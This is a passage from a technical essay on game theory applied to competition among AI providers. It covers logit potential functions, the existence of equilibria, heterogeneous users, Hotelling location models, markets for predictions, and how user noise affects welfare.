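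Matching pennies has no potential of any kind. If both coins show heads, Column gains by switching to tails. Row then gains by switching to tails, Column by switching back to heads, and Row by switching back to heads, which returns them to the start. A potential would have to rise with each of these four switches and still end at its original value, which is impossible. Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game without such a cycle of improving moves has a generalized ordinal potential.

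### Deriving the logit potential

Write mᵢ for provider i's margin and S for the denominator of the logit formula, the sum of exp(βV) over all options including abstaining. Provider i's payoff is mᵢ × exp(βVᵢ) / S, and its logarithm is

ln Uᵢ = ln mᵢ + βVᵢ − ln S.

The first two terms depend only on provider i's own action. The last term depends on everyone's actions but is the same for every provider. Artola Velasco and colleagues add up the first two terms over all providers and subtract ln S once:

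Φ = (ln m₁ + βV₁) + … + (ln m_N + βV_N) − ln S.

Now let provider i change its action. The other providers' terms stay the same, so

ΔΦ = Δ(ln mᵢ + βVᵢ) − Δ ln S = Δ ln Uᵢ.

Φ is therefore an exact potential for the logarithms of the payoffs. A payoff rises exactly when its logarithm does, so Φ is also an ordinal potential for the payoffs in dollars. (Theorem 1 of *Test-Time Compute Games* claims only a generalized ordinal potential, but its proof for noisy users gives this stronger result.)

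The potential must subtract ln S only once. The sum of all the providers' log payoffs subtracts it N times and is not a potential in general, because it also includes the harm that a provider's change does to its rivals.

For the running example at β = 1, the calculation is as follows.

| Provider 1, provider 2 | ln m₁ + βV₁ | ln m₂ + βV₂ | ln S | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, low | −0.84 | −1.70 | 1.43 | −3.97 |
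| Low, low | −1.69 | −1.70 | 1.69 | −5.08 |
| High, high | −0.84 | −9.68 | 1.01 | −11.53 |
| Low, high | −1.69 | −9.68 | 1.38 | −12.75 |

Φ is highest at the equilibrium found earlier, with provider 1 in high mode and provider 2 in low mode. From the lowest value of Φ, the market gets there in two changes, whichever provider moves first. The differences in Φ also match the payoffs. When provider 1 switches from low to high while provider 2 is in low mode, provider 1's payoff roughly triples, from 3.4 to 10.3 cents, and Φ rises by 1.11, the logarithm of that ratio.

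The logarithms are necessary for an exact potential. Suppose provider 1 switches from low to high, provider 2 does the same, provider 1 switches back, and then provider 2 switches back. If the dollar payoffs had an exact potential, the changes in the moving provider's payoff would sum to zero over this loop. They are +6.9, −4.3, −11.2 and +3.4 cents, which sum to −5.2 cents. The changes in log payoff are +1.11, −7.55, −1.22 and +7.67, which sum to zero apart from rounding.

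The same Φ works when providers set prices freely. A higher price raises mᵢ and lowers Vᵢ by the same amount, so the slope of Φ with respect to provider i's price is 1/mᵢ − β + βsᵢ. Setting this to zero gives mᵢ = 1 / (β(1 − sᵢ)), the margin formula from before. Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *Oligopoly, Complementarities, and Transformed Potentials*, credit Quint with noticing the logit potential for sellers with no production costs, in unpublished work in 2006, and extend it to sellers with costs and several products. They also point out that one can find an equilibrium by maximising one function instead of solving every company's equation at once.

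### The potential with perfectly rational users

With perfectly rational users, all providers but one earn nothing, and zero has no logarithm. Artola Velasco and colleagues therefore use a different function:

Φ = C × (second-highest value) + ln(winner's margin),

where C is a positive constant. There are only two ways for a provider to profit from a change. The winner can switch to a mode with a higher margin and still win. This leaves the second-highest value unchanged, so Φ rises. Or a losing provider can overtake the winner. The old winner's value then becomes the second-highest, which raises the first term, but the new winner may have a smaller margin, which lowers the second. C has to be large enough that Φ still rises.

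The variation in which provider 2's low mode is 59% accurate shows how large that can be. Suppose provider 2 is winning with this mode while provider 1 offers its high mode. Provider 2's mode is worth $0.555 and has a margin of $0.125, and provider 1's is worth $0.55. Provider 1 then switches to low mode and wins with a margin of $0.0625. The logarithm of the winner's margin falls by ln(2), or 0.69, while the second-highest value rises by only half a cent. Φ rises only if 0.005 × C is more than 0.69, so C must be above 139 per dollar. To cover every possible change, the proof divides the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest positive payoffs by the smallest gap between two providers' values, which here gives ln(4)/0.005, or about 277.

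Φ is only a generalized ordinal potential. In the original example, provider 2's switch from high to low mode raises Φ by raising the second-highest value from −$10.60 to $0.375, but provider 2 earns nothing either way. It is therefore an equilibrium for both providers to use high mode, even though Φ is not at a peak there.

The proof also assumes that the best offer beats abstaining. Otherwise, the top provider has no customers and might start earning money by switching to a better offer with a smaller margin, which could lower Φ. Treating abstention as another competitor with an arbitrary fixed margin repairs the proof.

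The two potentials are closely related. When β is large, ln S is approximately β times the highest value, so

Φ/β → (sum of all providers' values) − (highest value, counting abstention).

With two providers, at least one of which beats abstaining, this leaves the lower of their two values, which is again the second-highest. When provider 1 is in high mode and provider 2 is in low mode, Φ/β is 0.01 at β = 10, 0.34 at β = 100 and 0.37 at β = 1,000, approaching 0.375.

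The margins vanish from this limit because their logarithms do not grow with β, but they still determine the winner's choice of mode. Before we divide by β, the logit potential for two providers is approximately

β × (second-highest value) + ln m₁ + ln m₂.

So β replaces C, and the only other difference is the loser's margin. With three or more providers, Φ/β also includes the values offered by providers ranked third or lower, which the potential for rational users leaves out. This is the tie-breaking effect of noise described earlier.

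### What a potential does not guarantee

A potential can have several peaks, and each is an equilibrium. Take two identical providers, A and B, at β = 1, with V0 = 0. In low mode, their service has a quality of $2.35 and costs $1.00 to produce. In high mode, the quality is $2.50 and the cost is $2.00. With the usual 25% markup, low mode is worth $1.10 to users after subtracting the price, and its margin is 25 cents. High mode is worth nothing to them on average after subtracting the price, and its margin is 50 cents. The table gives the payoffs in cents per potential user, with A's first.

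| | B, low | B, high |
|---|---|---|
| A, low | 10.7, 10.7 | 15.0, 10.0 |
| A, high | 10.0, 15.0 | 16.7, 16.7 |

It is an equilibrium for both providers to choose low mode, and also for both to choose high mode. Low mode has half the margin of high mode, so it is more profitable only if it more than doubles a provider's share. It does when the rival is in low mode, raising the share from 20% to 43%. When the rival is in high mode, it raises the share from 33% to 60%, which is less than double. The price game, where providers could choose any price, had only one equilibrium, but a fixed menu of modes can produce more than one.

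Φ is −2.48 when both providers are in high mode, −2.52 when both are in low mode and −2.59 when they differ. The peak with both in high mode is therefore the higher one, but its welfare is much lower. There, two thirds of users buy a service worth 50 cents more than it costs to produce, so welfare is 33 cents per potential user. With both in low mode, 86% buy a service worth $1.35 more than it costs, and welfare is $1.16. Providers who maximise Φ are not maximising anything that users or society would want, because Φ increases with margins, while welfare does not depend on margins once the shares are fixed.

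The example also shows why the providers have to move one at a time. Suppose A is in low mode and B in high mode, and both switch to their best replies at the same moment. A moves to high and B to low. At the next step they swap back, and this continues forever. Either change alone would have raised Φ, but together they leave it at −2.59.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that this is the typical outcome for two players when the potential's values are random and each player has many actions. With high probability, the players quickly start alternating between two combinations of actions. As in the example, pairing one player's action from the first combination with the other player's action from the second gives an equilibrium. In their simulations with three or more players, simultaneous moves usually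 reached an equilibrium. Real markets are not random games, so these probabilities may not apply to AI companies. But two companies that revise their settings on the same day each month, each reacting to the other's previous choice, could fall into such a cycle.

If providers take turns, the order doesn't affect whether they reach an equilibrium, as long as everyone who can gain eventually gets a turn, though it can affect which one they reach. This is an advantage of having a potential. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (2021) shows that across games in general, best replies in a fixed rotation almost never lead to a pure equilibrium when there are many players or actions. When more than two players move in random order, they almost always reach a pure equilibrium if one exists.

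A potential alone does not guarantee that players reach an equilibrium quickly. Nine providers with seven modes each have about 40 million combinations, and the general bound allows a sequence of changes to pass through all of them. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding the Worst*, review results showing that best replies in potential games can take exponentially many steps and that finding a pure equilibrium is *PLS-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class of searches for a local optimum. Researchers believe there is no fast general method for this class. Ahunbay and colleagues also prove that finding a combination in which no player is making its single worst choice is just as hard, even though this is a weaker requirement.

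These are worst cases over all potential games, and logit competition is easier. As in the example of A and B, better offers from rivals never make a provider's best reply less attractive to users. So if all providers start with the mode that users value least and take turns choosing their best replies, the value each provider offers users can only go up. With seven modes, a provider can move up at most six times, so nine providers reach an equilibrium after at most 54 changes. Artola Velasco and colleagues let providers make any profitable change, not just the best one, and their simulated markets still settled after 44 steps with nine providers and 12 with three.

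### Testing the assumptions

The derivation requires each provider's payoff to split into a term that depends only on that provider's action and a term that all providers share. Several features of the compute game make this split possible.

One condition is that a provider's payoff is its market share times its own margin. Adding a fixed cost that is the same in every mode preserves the equilibrium because it does not change which mode is best, but a fixed cost that depends on the mode can remove the equilibrium. In a variant of the last example, provider A is unchanged, but B always has a margin of 40 cents and can raise the value of its service from zero to $1.10 by renting extra servers at a cost of 10 cents per potential user.

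1. When A is in high mode, the servers raise B's share from 33% to 60%. That earns B an extra 10.7 cents, so it rents them.
2. A now faces a better rival and switches to low mode.
3. Against A's low mode, the servers raise B's share only from 20% to 43%, which is worth 9.2 cents. B gives them up.
4. A returns to high mode, and the cycle starts again.

No combination is stable, so this market has no potential of any kind. This case is realistic for AI companies, which pay for data centres and training runs whether or not users arrive. The compute game avoids the problem because it counts only the cost of each query.

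Margins must also be positive, since a negative number has no logarithm. Nocke and Schutz therefore remove loss-making prices from the game. No provider would choose such a price in equilibrium, because a profitable price is better whatever rivals do. This reasoning fails only if a provider loses money whatever price it sets.

Suppose that B loses 25 cents per query in low mode and 50 cents in high mode, and cannot leave the market. When both providers are in high mode, B loses 16.7 cents per potential user and can reduce this to 15.0 by switching to low. A then switches to low too. B now loses 10.7 cents but would lose only 10.0 in high mode, so it switches back, A follows, and the cycle repeats. In effect, A is trying to raise the same function that B is trying to lower, as in matching pennies. But a company that sells below cost usually wants to gain users rather than minimize its losses,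 so this payoff is probably wrong for such a company.

The potential function also exists when providers make several offers each. A provider then earns the sum of m × exp(βV) over its offers, divided by S, and the logarithm of that sum replaces ln mᵢ + βVᵢ in the formula for Φ. Nocke and Schutz prove this for all demand with independence of irrelevant alternatives, including logit. Their result also holds when a regulator sets price caps or floors, which can make other methods of proving that an equilibrium exists fail. A cap removes some actions, but Φ still has a maximum among those that remain.

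The sum also shows that adding an offer raises a provider's profit exactly when the offer's margin is higher than the provider's current profit per potential user. In the running example at β = 1, provider 1 earns 10.3 cents per potential user in high mode. Adding its low mode, with a margin of 6.25 cents, would reduce this to 8.6 cents, because too many customers would move to the cheaper service. Listing the high mode twice instead would increase profit to 14.6 cents, which is another case of the clone problem.

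The rule explains two results in *Demand Analysis under Price Rigidity and Endogenous Assortment* (2025), which studies companies that choose which products to sell under logit demand. Each company does best by selling its most profitable products, down to some cutoff. There can also be several equilibria, because when a rival adds products, a company's profit falls and products with lower margins become worth adding. The equilibrium with the fewest products is best for every company.

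Independence of irrelevant alternatives is harder to drop. Nocke and Schutz find that only two forms of demand always produce an exact potential, whatever the companies' costs and whichever products they own, if the payoffs can first be transformed by an increasing function such as the logarithm. The first is demand with this independence property, for which the logarithm works. The second is a generalized form of linear demand, which needs no transformation. Other forms might still have an ordinal potential that no such transformation reveals, since there is no complete test for ordinal potentials. If ownership is fixed, more forms qualify. Nested logit, for example, keeps its potential when each company owns all the products in its nests. In a 2026 revision, Nocke and Schutz also cover baskets of products that people buy together.

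The most restrictive assumption is that all users assign the same values. With several user types, a provider's share is an average of fractions with different denominators, and the logarithm of an average does not split into separate terms. Some of these markets have no other potential either. In the earlier market with three groups of users, the two providers undercut each other until one returned to $1.86, so their profitable changes formed a cycle, which a potential would rule out.

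If an assumption is only slightly wrong, the market may still come close to an equilibrium. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) proves that when a finite game is close to a potential game, randomly chosen players making profitable changes end up near equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain much by changing. This is because Φ returns to its starting value over any cycle. If each change in log payoff differs from the change in Φ by at most 0.01, the gains over a cycle of four changes add up to at most 0.04, so no provider in that cycle gains more than about 4% from a change. The bound grows with the length of the cycle, so it is useful for two providers with two modes each but not for a market with 40 million combinations.

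## When users differ: equilibria that noise keeps, restores or cannot restore

The potential function for logit competition requires all users to assign the same values to the offers. Suppose instead that half of the users in the running example value a percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, as before, and the other half at 1 cent. Demand from each group still follows the logit rule, but total demand does not. At β = 1, with provider 1 in high mode and provider 2 in low mode, provider 1 serves 41% of the users who care more about accuracy and 27% of the others, or 34% overall.

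In general, let fₖ be the fraction of users who belong to type k, and let Sₖ be the logit denominator for that type. Provider i's payoff is

Uᵢ = mᵢ × (f₁ × exp(βVᵢ₁)/S₁ + f₂ × exp(βVᵢ₂)/S₂ + …).

The logarithm of this sum does not split into separate terms, so the earlier argument fails. In the example, the two denominators are 4.19 and 2.59, and how much each matters to a provider depends on where its customers come from. That mix differs between providers, so they no longer share a common term like the single ln S in the earlier argument.

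A market without this potential may still have a pure equilibrium. Whether it does, and whether noise helps, depends on how the users differ.

### Platforms that choose from the same models

Wei and colleagues study platforms that license AI models from a common pool instead of building their own. Each platform offers one model. A model's *score* for a user type is the average quality of its output for those users. From each type, a platform earns its market share times that score. Users pay nothing and must choose a platform, so the score is also the value of the offer to them.

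Their example of a market with no pure equilibrium has two platforms, three models and three equally common user types.

| User type | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Under the winner-take-all rule, two platforms with the same model earn 0.05 each. If their models differ, one platform wins two user types and earns 0.10, while the other wins one and earns 0.067. Model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1, as in rock-paper-scissors. A platform earning 0.05 or 0.067 can always switch to a model that earns 0.10, so no pair of choices is stable.

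Wei and colleagues prove that a little noise does not restore an equilibrium, using the same kind of argument as for the compute game. Without noise, some platform can gain at least 0.033 by switching from any pair of choices. When β is above about 25 (τ below 0.04 in their notation, where τ = 1/β), noise changes each payoff by at most a quarter of that amount, so switching still raises that platform's payoff.

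A direct calculation shows that no amount of noise helps in this market. Suppose the rival offers model 2.

1. Model 1 is better by 0.1 for types A and C and worth nothing to type B. It earns 0.1 × a, where a = 1/(1 + exp(−0.1β)) is its share of types A and C.
2. Model 3 is worse by 0.1 for type B, better by 0.2 for type C and worth nothing to type A. It earns (0.1 × (1 − a) + 0.2 × b)/3, where b = 1/(1 + exp(−0.2β)).
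3. Let t = tanh(0.05β), which rises from 0 towards 1 as β grows. Then a = (1 + t)/2 and b = (1 + 2t/(1 + t²))/2, so model 1 earns more than model 3 by (0.2/3) × t³/(1 + t²).
4. Copying the rival's model 2 earns 0.05, which is 0.05t less than model 1 earns.

Both differences are positive whenever β is above zero, so model 1 is the best reply to model 2. By symmetry, model 2 is the best reply to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. The platforms therefore keep switching models at every finite level of noise. The advantage shrinks quickly as noise increases, from 0.033 with perfectly rational users to 0.0054 at β = 10 and 0.000008 at β = 1, so a tiny cost of changing models would stop the cycle when users are very noisy.

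Noise cannot restore an equilibrium here because the models are symmetric. As in the compute game, a platform's offer hardly affects its share when β is close to zero, so it picks the model with the highest average score. If one model has a strictly higher average than the rest, there is then an equilibrium in which every platform adopts it. In the example, no model does, because all three average 0.1. If model 1 scored 0.01 more with every type, perfectly rational users would still produce a cycle, but there would be a pure equilibrium at any β below about 10.6. Both platforms would choose model 1 at β below about 2.2, and one would choose model 1 and the other model 3 at β between about 2.2 and 10.6.

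More competition can also produce an equilibrium where noise cannot. If a third platform joins the original market and users are perfectly rational, each platform can offer a different model, win one type of user and earn 0.067. This is an equilibrium because a platform that copied another's model would earn at most 0.05.

### When moderate noise removes an equilibrium

Wei and colleagues also give an example of a cycle at a fixed noise level, τ = 0.1 (β = 10), with two equally common user types. The following scores reproduce all the payoffs in their example.

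| Model | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.833 | 0.784 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.935 | 0.542 |
| 3 | 0.934 | 0.543 | 0.739 |

Model 1 is good for everyone, model 2 specializes in type B users, and model 3 is best for type A users. With these scores, the outcome changes several times as users' choices become noisier.

| β | Models chosen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Above 10.7 | 2 and 3 |
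| 7.1 to 10.7 | No pure equilibrium |
| 4.8 to 7.1 | 1 and 3 |
| Below 4.8 | 1 and 1 |

When users are perfectly rational, two specialists offering models 2 and 3 are in equilibrium. If the platform with model 3 switched to model 1, it would keep type A but still win nobody from type B. At β = 10, however, model 1 attracts 27% of type B because it is only 0.102 worse for them than model 2, and this share is enough to make model 1 the better reply. The rival then moves from model 2 to model 3, which makes model 2 attractive again, and the cycle continues. The market therefore has a pure equilibrium when users are very accurate or very noisy, but not in between.

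It is unclear how often real markets would fall into such a gap. Wei and colleagues' synthetic simulations, with up to six models, up to six platforms and twelve user types, always had an equilibrium, but some of their simulations with image generators cycled. Both sets of simulations used the winner-take-all rule.

Noise also affects two of their other results. One is that adding a model to the pool can leave users worse off. In their example, type A scores two models at 0.90 and 0.85, and type B scores them at 0.35 and 0.80. When users are rational, two platforms each offer a different model, and each user's best available model is worth 0.85 on average. If a third model is added, worth 0.91 to type A and 0.77 to type B, both platforms switch to it and the average falls to 0.84. But this harm requires very accurate users. Below a β of about 48, both platforms would already have chosen the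 second model, giving users an average of 0.825, so the third model would help.

The other result is a condition under which one large user type leads every platform to the same model, but the published condition is too weak. Suppose 40% of users score one model at 0.90 and another at 0.80, while two other types, with 30% of users each, score them at 0.80 and 0.81. The formula requires the largest type to have only 17% of users, so it predicts that both platforms can settle on the first model, where each earns 0.42. But a platform that switched would win the other 60% of users and earn 0.486. The proof counts only the 0.01 difference in score on those users and leaves out the extra users the platform gains. With enough noise (β below about 185), the prediction becomes correct, because a 0.01 advantage no longer wins enough of those users.

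### Sellers on a line

Users also differ on Hotelling's street, where each address is in effect a user type. Hotelling expected two sellers to move towards each other until they met near the middle, an idea economists call the *principle of minimum differentiation*. d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that the argument fails because no price equilibrium exists when the sellers are too close together.

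For example, take a street 1 km long on which carrying a purchase home costs $1 per km. Two shops stand 400 metres apart, each 300 metres from its nearest end of the street. In a price equilibrium, both would charge $1 above cost and serve half the street, earning 50 cents per potential customer. But a shop that charged just under 60 cents above cost would win every customer and earn almost 60 cents, so there is no equilibrium. If each shop were 200 metres from its end, undercutting would earn less than 40 cents, so neither shop would gain by it.

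de Palma, Thisse and colleagues (1985), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity*, rescued Hotelling's conclusion by letting customers differ in their tastes as well as their addresses. If these differences are large enough, any number of firms can locate at the centre and charge more than their costs. Under the logit rule, the differences enter as the random errors ε, and one can calculate how large they must be.

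All n sellers charge the same fixed price and stand at the centre of a street of length L. Customers are spread evenly along the street, and carrying costs are c per unit of distance. If one seller moves a short distance z towards one end, it gets closer to about half of the customers and further from the rest.

1. With n sellers at the centre, each has a share s = 1/n of every customer's demand. A small change in distance changes this share at the rate s′ = βc × s(1 − s), and the rate itself changes by s″ = β²c² × s(1 − s)(1 − 2s).
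2. To a first approximation, the gains on one side cancel the losses on the other. If s is below one half, s″ is positive, so the gains are slightly larger.
3. The seller has also moved past a few customers, who are not as much closer to it as those further along. Including them, its total sales change by about z² × (L × s″/2 − s′).
4. This is negative, so that moving does not pay, if βcL × (1 − 2/n)/2 is less than 1.

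With two sellers, the condition always holds. With three, it holds only if β is at most 6/(cL), which is 6 per dollar on the example street. Checking longer moves gives no stricter limit. A seller who moved 100 metres would raise its share from 33.3% to 38% at β = 20, but would lower it to 33.0% at β = 4.

Noise restores an equilibrium here, since three sellers have none when customers are perfectly rational. If all three stand together, one can step to one side and take almost half the street. If they spread out, the outer two gain by moving inwards, until the middle seller has so few customers that it jumps to the outside.

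When sellers choose their prices and locations together, a seller that moves can also change its price, so its share s could be anything between 0 and 1. The condition then has to hold for every s, and βcL ≤ 2 is enough for any number of sellers. Once all the sellers are at the centre, the margin formula for identical providers applies. With two sellers and β = 2 on the example street, each charges $1 above cost. The noise required is substantial, because the error on each offer has a standard deviation of 64 cents, more than the 50 cents it costs to carry a purchase the half kilometre from the centre to the end of the street.

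According to *Spatial multiproduct competition* (Kilani and de Palma, 2023), d'Aspremont and colleagues restored the equilibrium by making transport costs rise with the square of the distance, and the two firms then moved to opposite ends of the street instead of clustering. So whether competitors imitate or avoid each other depends on how the modeller restores the equilibrium. The same question arises for products, since a position on the street can stand for a characteristic such as how cautious an AI model is.

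*Two is enough* (2023), a paper on price competition with network effects, describes sufficient differences among consumers as the standard solution to the jumps in Bertrand's model. But the kind of difference matters, and Caplin and Nalebuff's theorem requires tastes to have a density that is concave in a weak sense and covers a region without gaps. A few distinct user types, such as those in Wei and colleagues' examples, don't meet this condition because there are large gaps between them.

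When customers live at only a few addresses, adding sellers can ensure that a pure equilibrium exists. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves this for Hotelling's location game with perfectly rational customers. If the address with the fewest customers has a fraction p of all customers, there is a pure equilibrium once the number of sellers is at least 2/p, with two or more sellers at every address. For example, if p is 10%, 20 sellers are enough.

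### Markets where an answer is right or wrong

Differences between users do not rule out an equilibrium in a market for predictions if every prediction is either right or wrong. In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, which the first section introduced, each provider chooses a predictor and earns its market share. A correct prediction is worth 1 to a user and a wrong one 0, and users choose by the logit rule. Users differ a great deal, because a predictor that is right for one may be wrong for another.

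Suppose k of the m providers are right about a particular user, and write q = exp(−β) for the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. Then

- a provider that is right gets a share of 1/(k + (m − k)q), and
- a provider that is wrong gets q/(k + (m − k)q).

These shares depend on how many providers are right but not on which ones. So a provider's gain from being right about a user depends only on how many of its rivals are right. The table gives this gain, in percentage points of that user's demand, for a market with three providers.

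| Rivals who are right | Gain with rational users | Gain at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 24 |
| 1 | 50 | 21 |
| 2 | 33 | 18 |

This makes the market a *congestion game*, the class of games for which Rosenthal first found potential functions. A driver's travel time on a road depends on the number of other drivers who choose it. Similarly, the benefit of serving a user here depends on the number of rivals who serve that user well. (A provider also gets some demand from users it is wrong about, but this part depends only on its rivals' choices.)

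The potential is an average over all users, in which a user about whom k providers are right contributes the sum of the first k gains in the table. When a provider changes its predictor and becomes right or wrong about a user, that user's sum changes by exactly the share that the provider gains or loses. The average is therefore an exact potential for the market shares at every β, with no logarithms. If there are finitely many users, there are finitely many patterns of right and wrong answers, so a pure equilibrium exists.

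In the earlier example, three providers serve a population split 60 to 40. With rational users, the potential is 0.90 when all three give the majority's answer and 0.967 when one gives the minority's answer. The provider that switches gains the difference of 0.067, as its share rises from a third to 40%.

In *A Market for Accuracy*, Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) credit Omer Ben-Porat and Moshe Tennenholtz with the result for a similar market without noise, in which users choose at random among the providers that are right and abstain if none is. Letting users abstain does not affect the argument, because it adds the same constant to the denominator for every provider.

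Whether users can abstain affects how much providers want to differ. Suppose one predictor is right for 90% of users and another for 88%, and both are right for 82%. Then 8% of users get a correct answer only from the better predictor and 6% only from the other. In Einav and Rosenfeld's market, two providers with the better predictor serve 45% each. If one switches to the less accurate predictor, its share rises to 47% and its rival's to 49%, and the proportion of users who get a correct answer rises from 90% to 96%. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, where nobody abstains, the same switch would lower the provider's share from 50% to 49%.

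Einav and Rosenfeld show that two providers choosing between two predictors will choose different ones if the gap in accuracy is at most a third of the proportion of users for whom exactly one predictor is right. Here that proportion is 14%, so the providers will choose differently because the gap of 2 percentage points is below the limit of 4.7. Each provider would prefer the other to take the less accurate predictor, so moving first can be a disadvantage.

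The argument for an equilibrium at any β requires predictors to give definite answers. If one predictor is right about a user with probability 70% and another with probability 80%, the shares depend on those probabilities as well as on a count of predictors. Wei and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example has three levels of quality, and its cycle would persist even if platforms cared only about market share, which cannot happen with two levels.

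The argument also requires each provider's payoff to be proportional to its market share. Profit per customer may differ between providers, but if it depends on the predictor chosen, the argument can fail. Predictors may have fixed development costs. In the compute game, such costs could remove the equilibrium because the potential tracked the logarithms of payoffs. Here the potential tracks the shares themselves, so each predictor's cost, divided by the provider's profit per customer, can be subtracted from it.

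### Better predictions, worse outcomes

Jagadeesan and colleagues use this market to show that better data can give users worse predictions. In the example with a 60 to 40 split, the providers know nothing about individual users, and a single provider would be wrong 40% of the time. With three providers, one gives the minority's answer, so every rational user finds a provider that is right about them.

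Now suppose the providers see a signal that divides users into two equal groups. In the first group, 40% of users need the answer 1, and in the second, 80% do. A single provider would now be wrong only 30% of the time. Competing providers still split in the first group. In the second, all three answer 1, because a provider that switched to 0 would serve 20% of the group instead of a third. One fifth of the second group therefore gets a wrong answer from all three providers, which raises the overall error rate from zero to 10%.

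In general, with m equally well-known providers and two possible answers, rational users can get either answer when the minority makes up more than 1/m of their group. When the minority is smaller than that, everyone gets the majority's answer. Better data can shrink a minority's share below 1/m, and providers then ignore it.

Noise raises this threshold. By the formulas above, a provider gains by serving a minority only if the minority's share of the group is above

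(1 + (m − 1)q) / (m(1 + q)).

This threshold is 1/m for rational users and approaches one half as β goes to zero. Noisy users reward a provider less for being the only one that is right, so its best strategy is closer to maximising plain accuracy. With three providers, a minority of 40% gets its own answer only if β is above ln(4) (about 1.39). The table gives the resulting error rates.

| β | Error rate without the signal | Error rate with the signal |
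|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0% | 10% |
| 3.3 | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 16.2% |
| Below 1.39 | 40% | 30% |

Better data therefore does harm in this example only when users are accurate enough to make specialising worthwhile. When users are noisier, better data helps, but they get many more wrong answers with or without it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals in simulations with moderate noise (β = 10). The users were 50,000 images from a standard data set, and the providers trained simple classifiers on features from one of five image networks. With three providers and two image categories, users got fewer wrong answers with features from VGG16 than with features from AlexNet, although a single provider would have made substantially more errors with VGG16. AlexNet also gave better results than the stronger ResNet50 with five or eight providers, but not with three or four.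 These classifiers output probabilities, so the exact potential does not apply to them, and the researchers searched for equilibria by letting providers improve their classifiers in turn.

Einav and Rosenfeld are more optimistic. In their experiments, the proportion of users with at least one accurate provider reached its maximum with only a few providers, after one round of updates. The two findings are compatible because Einav and Rosenfeld study what competition adds with fixed data, while Jagadeesan and colleagues study the effect of improving the data.

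### When one provider is better known

These results assume that users treat equally good providers alike. Jagadeesan and colleagues also consider *market reputations*, which multiply each provider's logit weight. A provider's gain from being right then depends on which rivals are right, not just how many, because it loses more of a user's demand to a famous rival than to an obscure one. As a result, the potential function no longer exists.

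Suppose the population is again split 60 to 40, and two providers have reputations of 70% and 30%, so they serve those shares of users when both give the same answer. With rational users, this market cycles.

1. Both give the majority's answer. The smaller provider switches to the minority's answer and raises its share from 30% to 40%.
2. The larger provider now has 60%. It copies the smaller one and gets back to 70%.
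3. The smaller provider returns to the majority's answer and gets 60%.
4. The larger provider copies it again, and both are back where they started.

As in matching pennies, one player wants to differ and the other wants to match. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that there is no pure equilibrium whenever the minority's share of users is larger than the smaller provider's reputation. With noise, this cutoff becomes

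(w + q(1 − w)) / (1 + q),

where w is the smaller provider's reputation. It rises from w with rational users towards one half as β falls to zero. In the example, it reaches 40% at q = 1/3, or β = 1.10. Below that, the smaller provider gains too little from being different, and both providers settle on the majority's answer. Enough noise thus restores a pure equilibrium for any minority smaller than half the population.

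That equilibrium can be worse for users than the instability it replaces. When there is no pure equilibrium, the providers can randomise. With rational users, the larger provider gives the majority's answer 75% of the time and the smaller one 25%, and 19% of users get a wrong answer. When noise leads both providers to give the majority's answer, 40% of users get a wrong answer.

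## What user noise does to welfare

Under the logit rule, some users in the running example pay provider 2 for an offer worth 37.5 cents when provider 1 has one worth 55 cents. This is a loss if they misjudged the offers, but it may not be if they have reasons that the average values leave out, such as preferring the way provider 2's model writes. Users' welfare differs between the two cases even though the market shares are the same.

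### Error or taste

If the noise is taste, the random term ε in McFadden's derivation is part of what a user actually gets. Each user then receives the highest Vᵢ + εᵢ on offer, and by the earlier formula for the highest of several Gumbel variables this averages

users' welfare = (1/β) × ln(exp(βV0) + exp(βV1) + … + exp(βVN)),

apart from a constant of 0.577/β that is the same whatever is on offer. Economists call this measure the *log-sum*. In the running example at β = 1, with provider 1 in high mode and provider 2 in low mode, it is $1.43 per query.

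Small and Rosen (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, showed how to measure welfare changes from demand. Suppose provider 1 cuts its price by a cent. Its existing customers, 41% of users, save a cent each. The few users who switch to it gain almost nothing, because they were nearly indifferent before. The average gain per user is therefore 0.41 cents. Adding up these gains as the price falls from a level at which nobody buys gives the area under the demand curve. Under the logit rule, this area is a change in the log-sum.

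If the noise is error, ε exists only in the user's judgement, and users get the plain value of whatever they choose. Their welfare is the average of the values weighted by the shares, 0.41 × $0.55 + 0.35 × $0.375, or $0.36. The difference between $1.43 and $0.36 has a simple form. Taking logarithms of the logit formula and averaging over the shares gives

log-sum = share-weighted value + H/β,

where H is the *entropy* of the shares, −(s₀ ln s₀ + s₁ ln s₁ + …). Entropy is zero when everybody chooses the same option and reaches its maximum, ln(N + 1), when all the options have equal shares.

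*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to bound the loss from users' errors. A noisy user loses at most the logarithm of the number of options, divided by β, compared with always choosing the best option. With three options, that is $1.10 at β = 1 and 11 cents at β = 10, though the actual losses in the example are only 19 cents and 2.8 cents. With two options, the loss is never more than 0.28/β, and it is largest when their values differ by 1.28/β. Users often choose the worse of two offers that are closer than this, but they lose little by it, and they seldom make that mistake when the offers are further apart.

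Whether noise is treated as taste or error matters most when a new provider copies an existing one. If users must buy and only one service exists, adding an identical second service raises the log-sum by ln(2)/β, or 69 cents at β = 1. This gain is reasonable if the two services differ in ways that users care about but the model leaves out. If the noise is error, the second service adds nothing in this case. In the running example, copying provider 1's offer adds 5.6 cents even if the noise is error, but only because the extra listing draws users away from worse options, which is the clone problem.

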